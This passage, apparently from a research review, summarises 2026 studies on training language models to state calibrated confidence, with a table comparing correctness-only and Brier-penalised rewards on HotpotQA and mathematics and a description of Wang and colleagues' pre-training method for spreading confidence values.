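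Damani and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They trained another copy on mathematics. The table compares the two rewards on the training task and on different kinds of questions.

| Training task and reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
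|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Before this training, the calibration error on the new tasks was 0.40 to 0.45. The ordinary reward increased it, while the Brier penalty roughly halved it. Much of the gain therefore carried over, but confidence still differed from accuracy by a large margin, 21 to 25 percentage points on average. The model also gave contradictory answers to the same new question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, trained confidence followed consistency more than accuracy on unfamiliar questions, which suggests one reason why such gains weaken.

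The proof concerns the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before reinforcement learning. Training adjusts how readily a model states each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model has a 30% chance of being right but says "95%" 99 times out of 100 and "30%" once, training pushes it towards "30%" about 25 times more weakly than if it said each value half the time.

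After training with the Brier penalty, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Its calibration error had fallen during training, but its confidence had not become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports another attempt, in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned that run only lightly, so it is weak evidence against the method.

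Accuracy can suffer as well. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a training run in which accuracy peaked at about step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), adjustments that make an overconfident model more accurate tend to conflict with those that improve its calibration, so the paper proposes training the answer and the confidence with separate signals.

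Wang and colleagues instead prepare the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target confidence for an answer is the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that are right. If 40% are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. They train on equal numbers of examples at each target value, so the model starts reinforcement learning with a wide range of confidences to learn from. Across 16 sets of questions, including general reasoning tasks unlike the mathematics used in training, this improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy.
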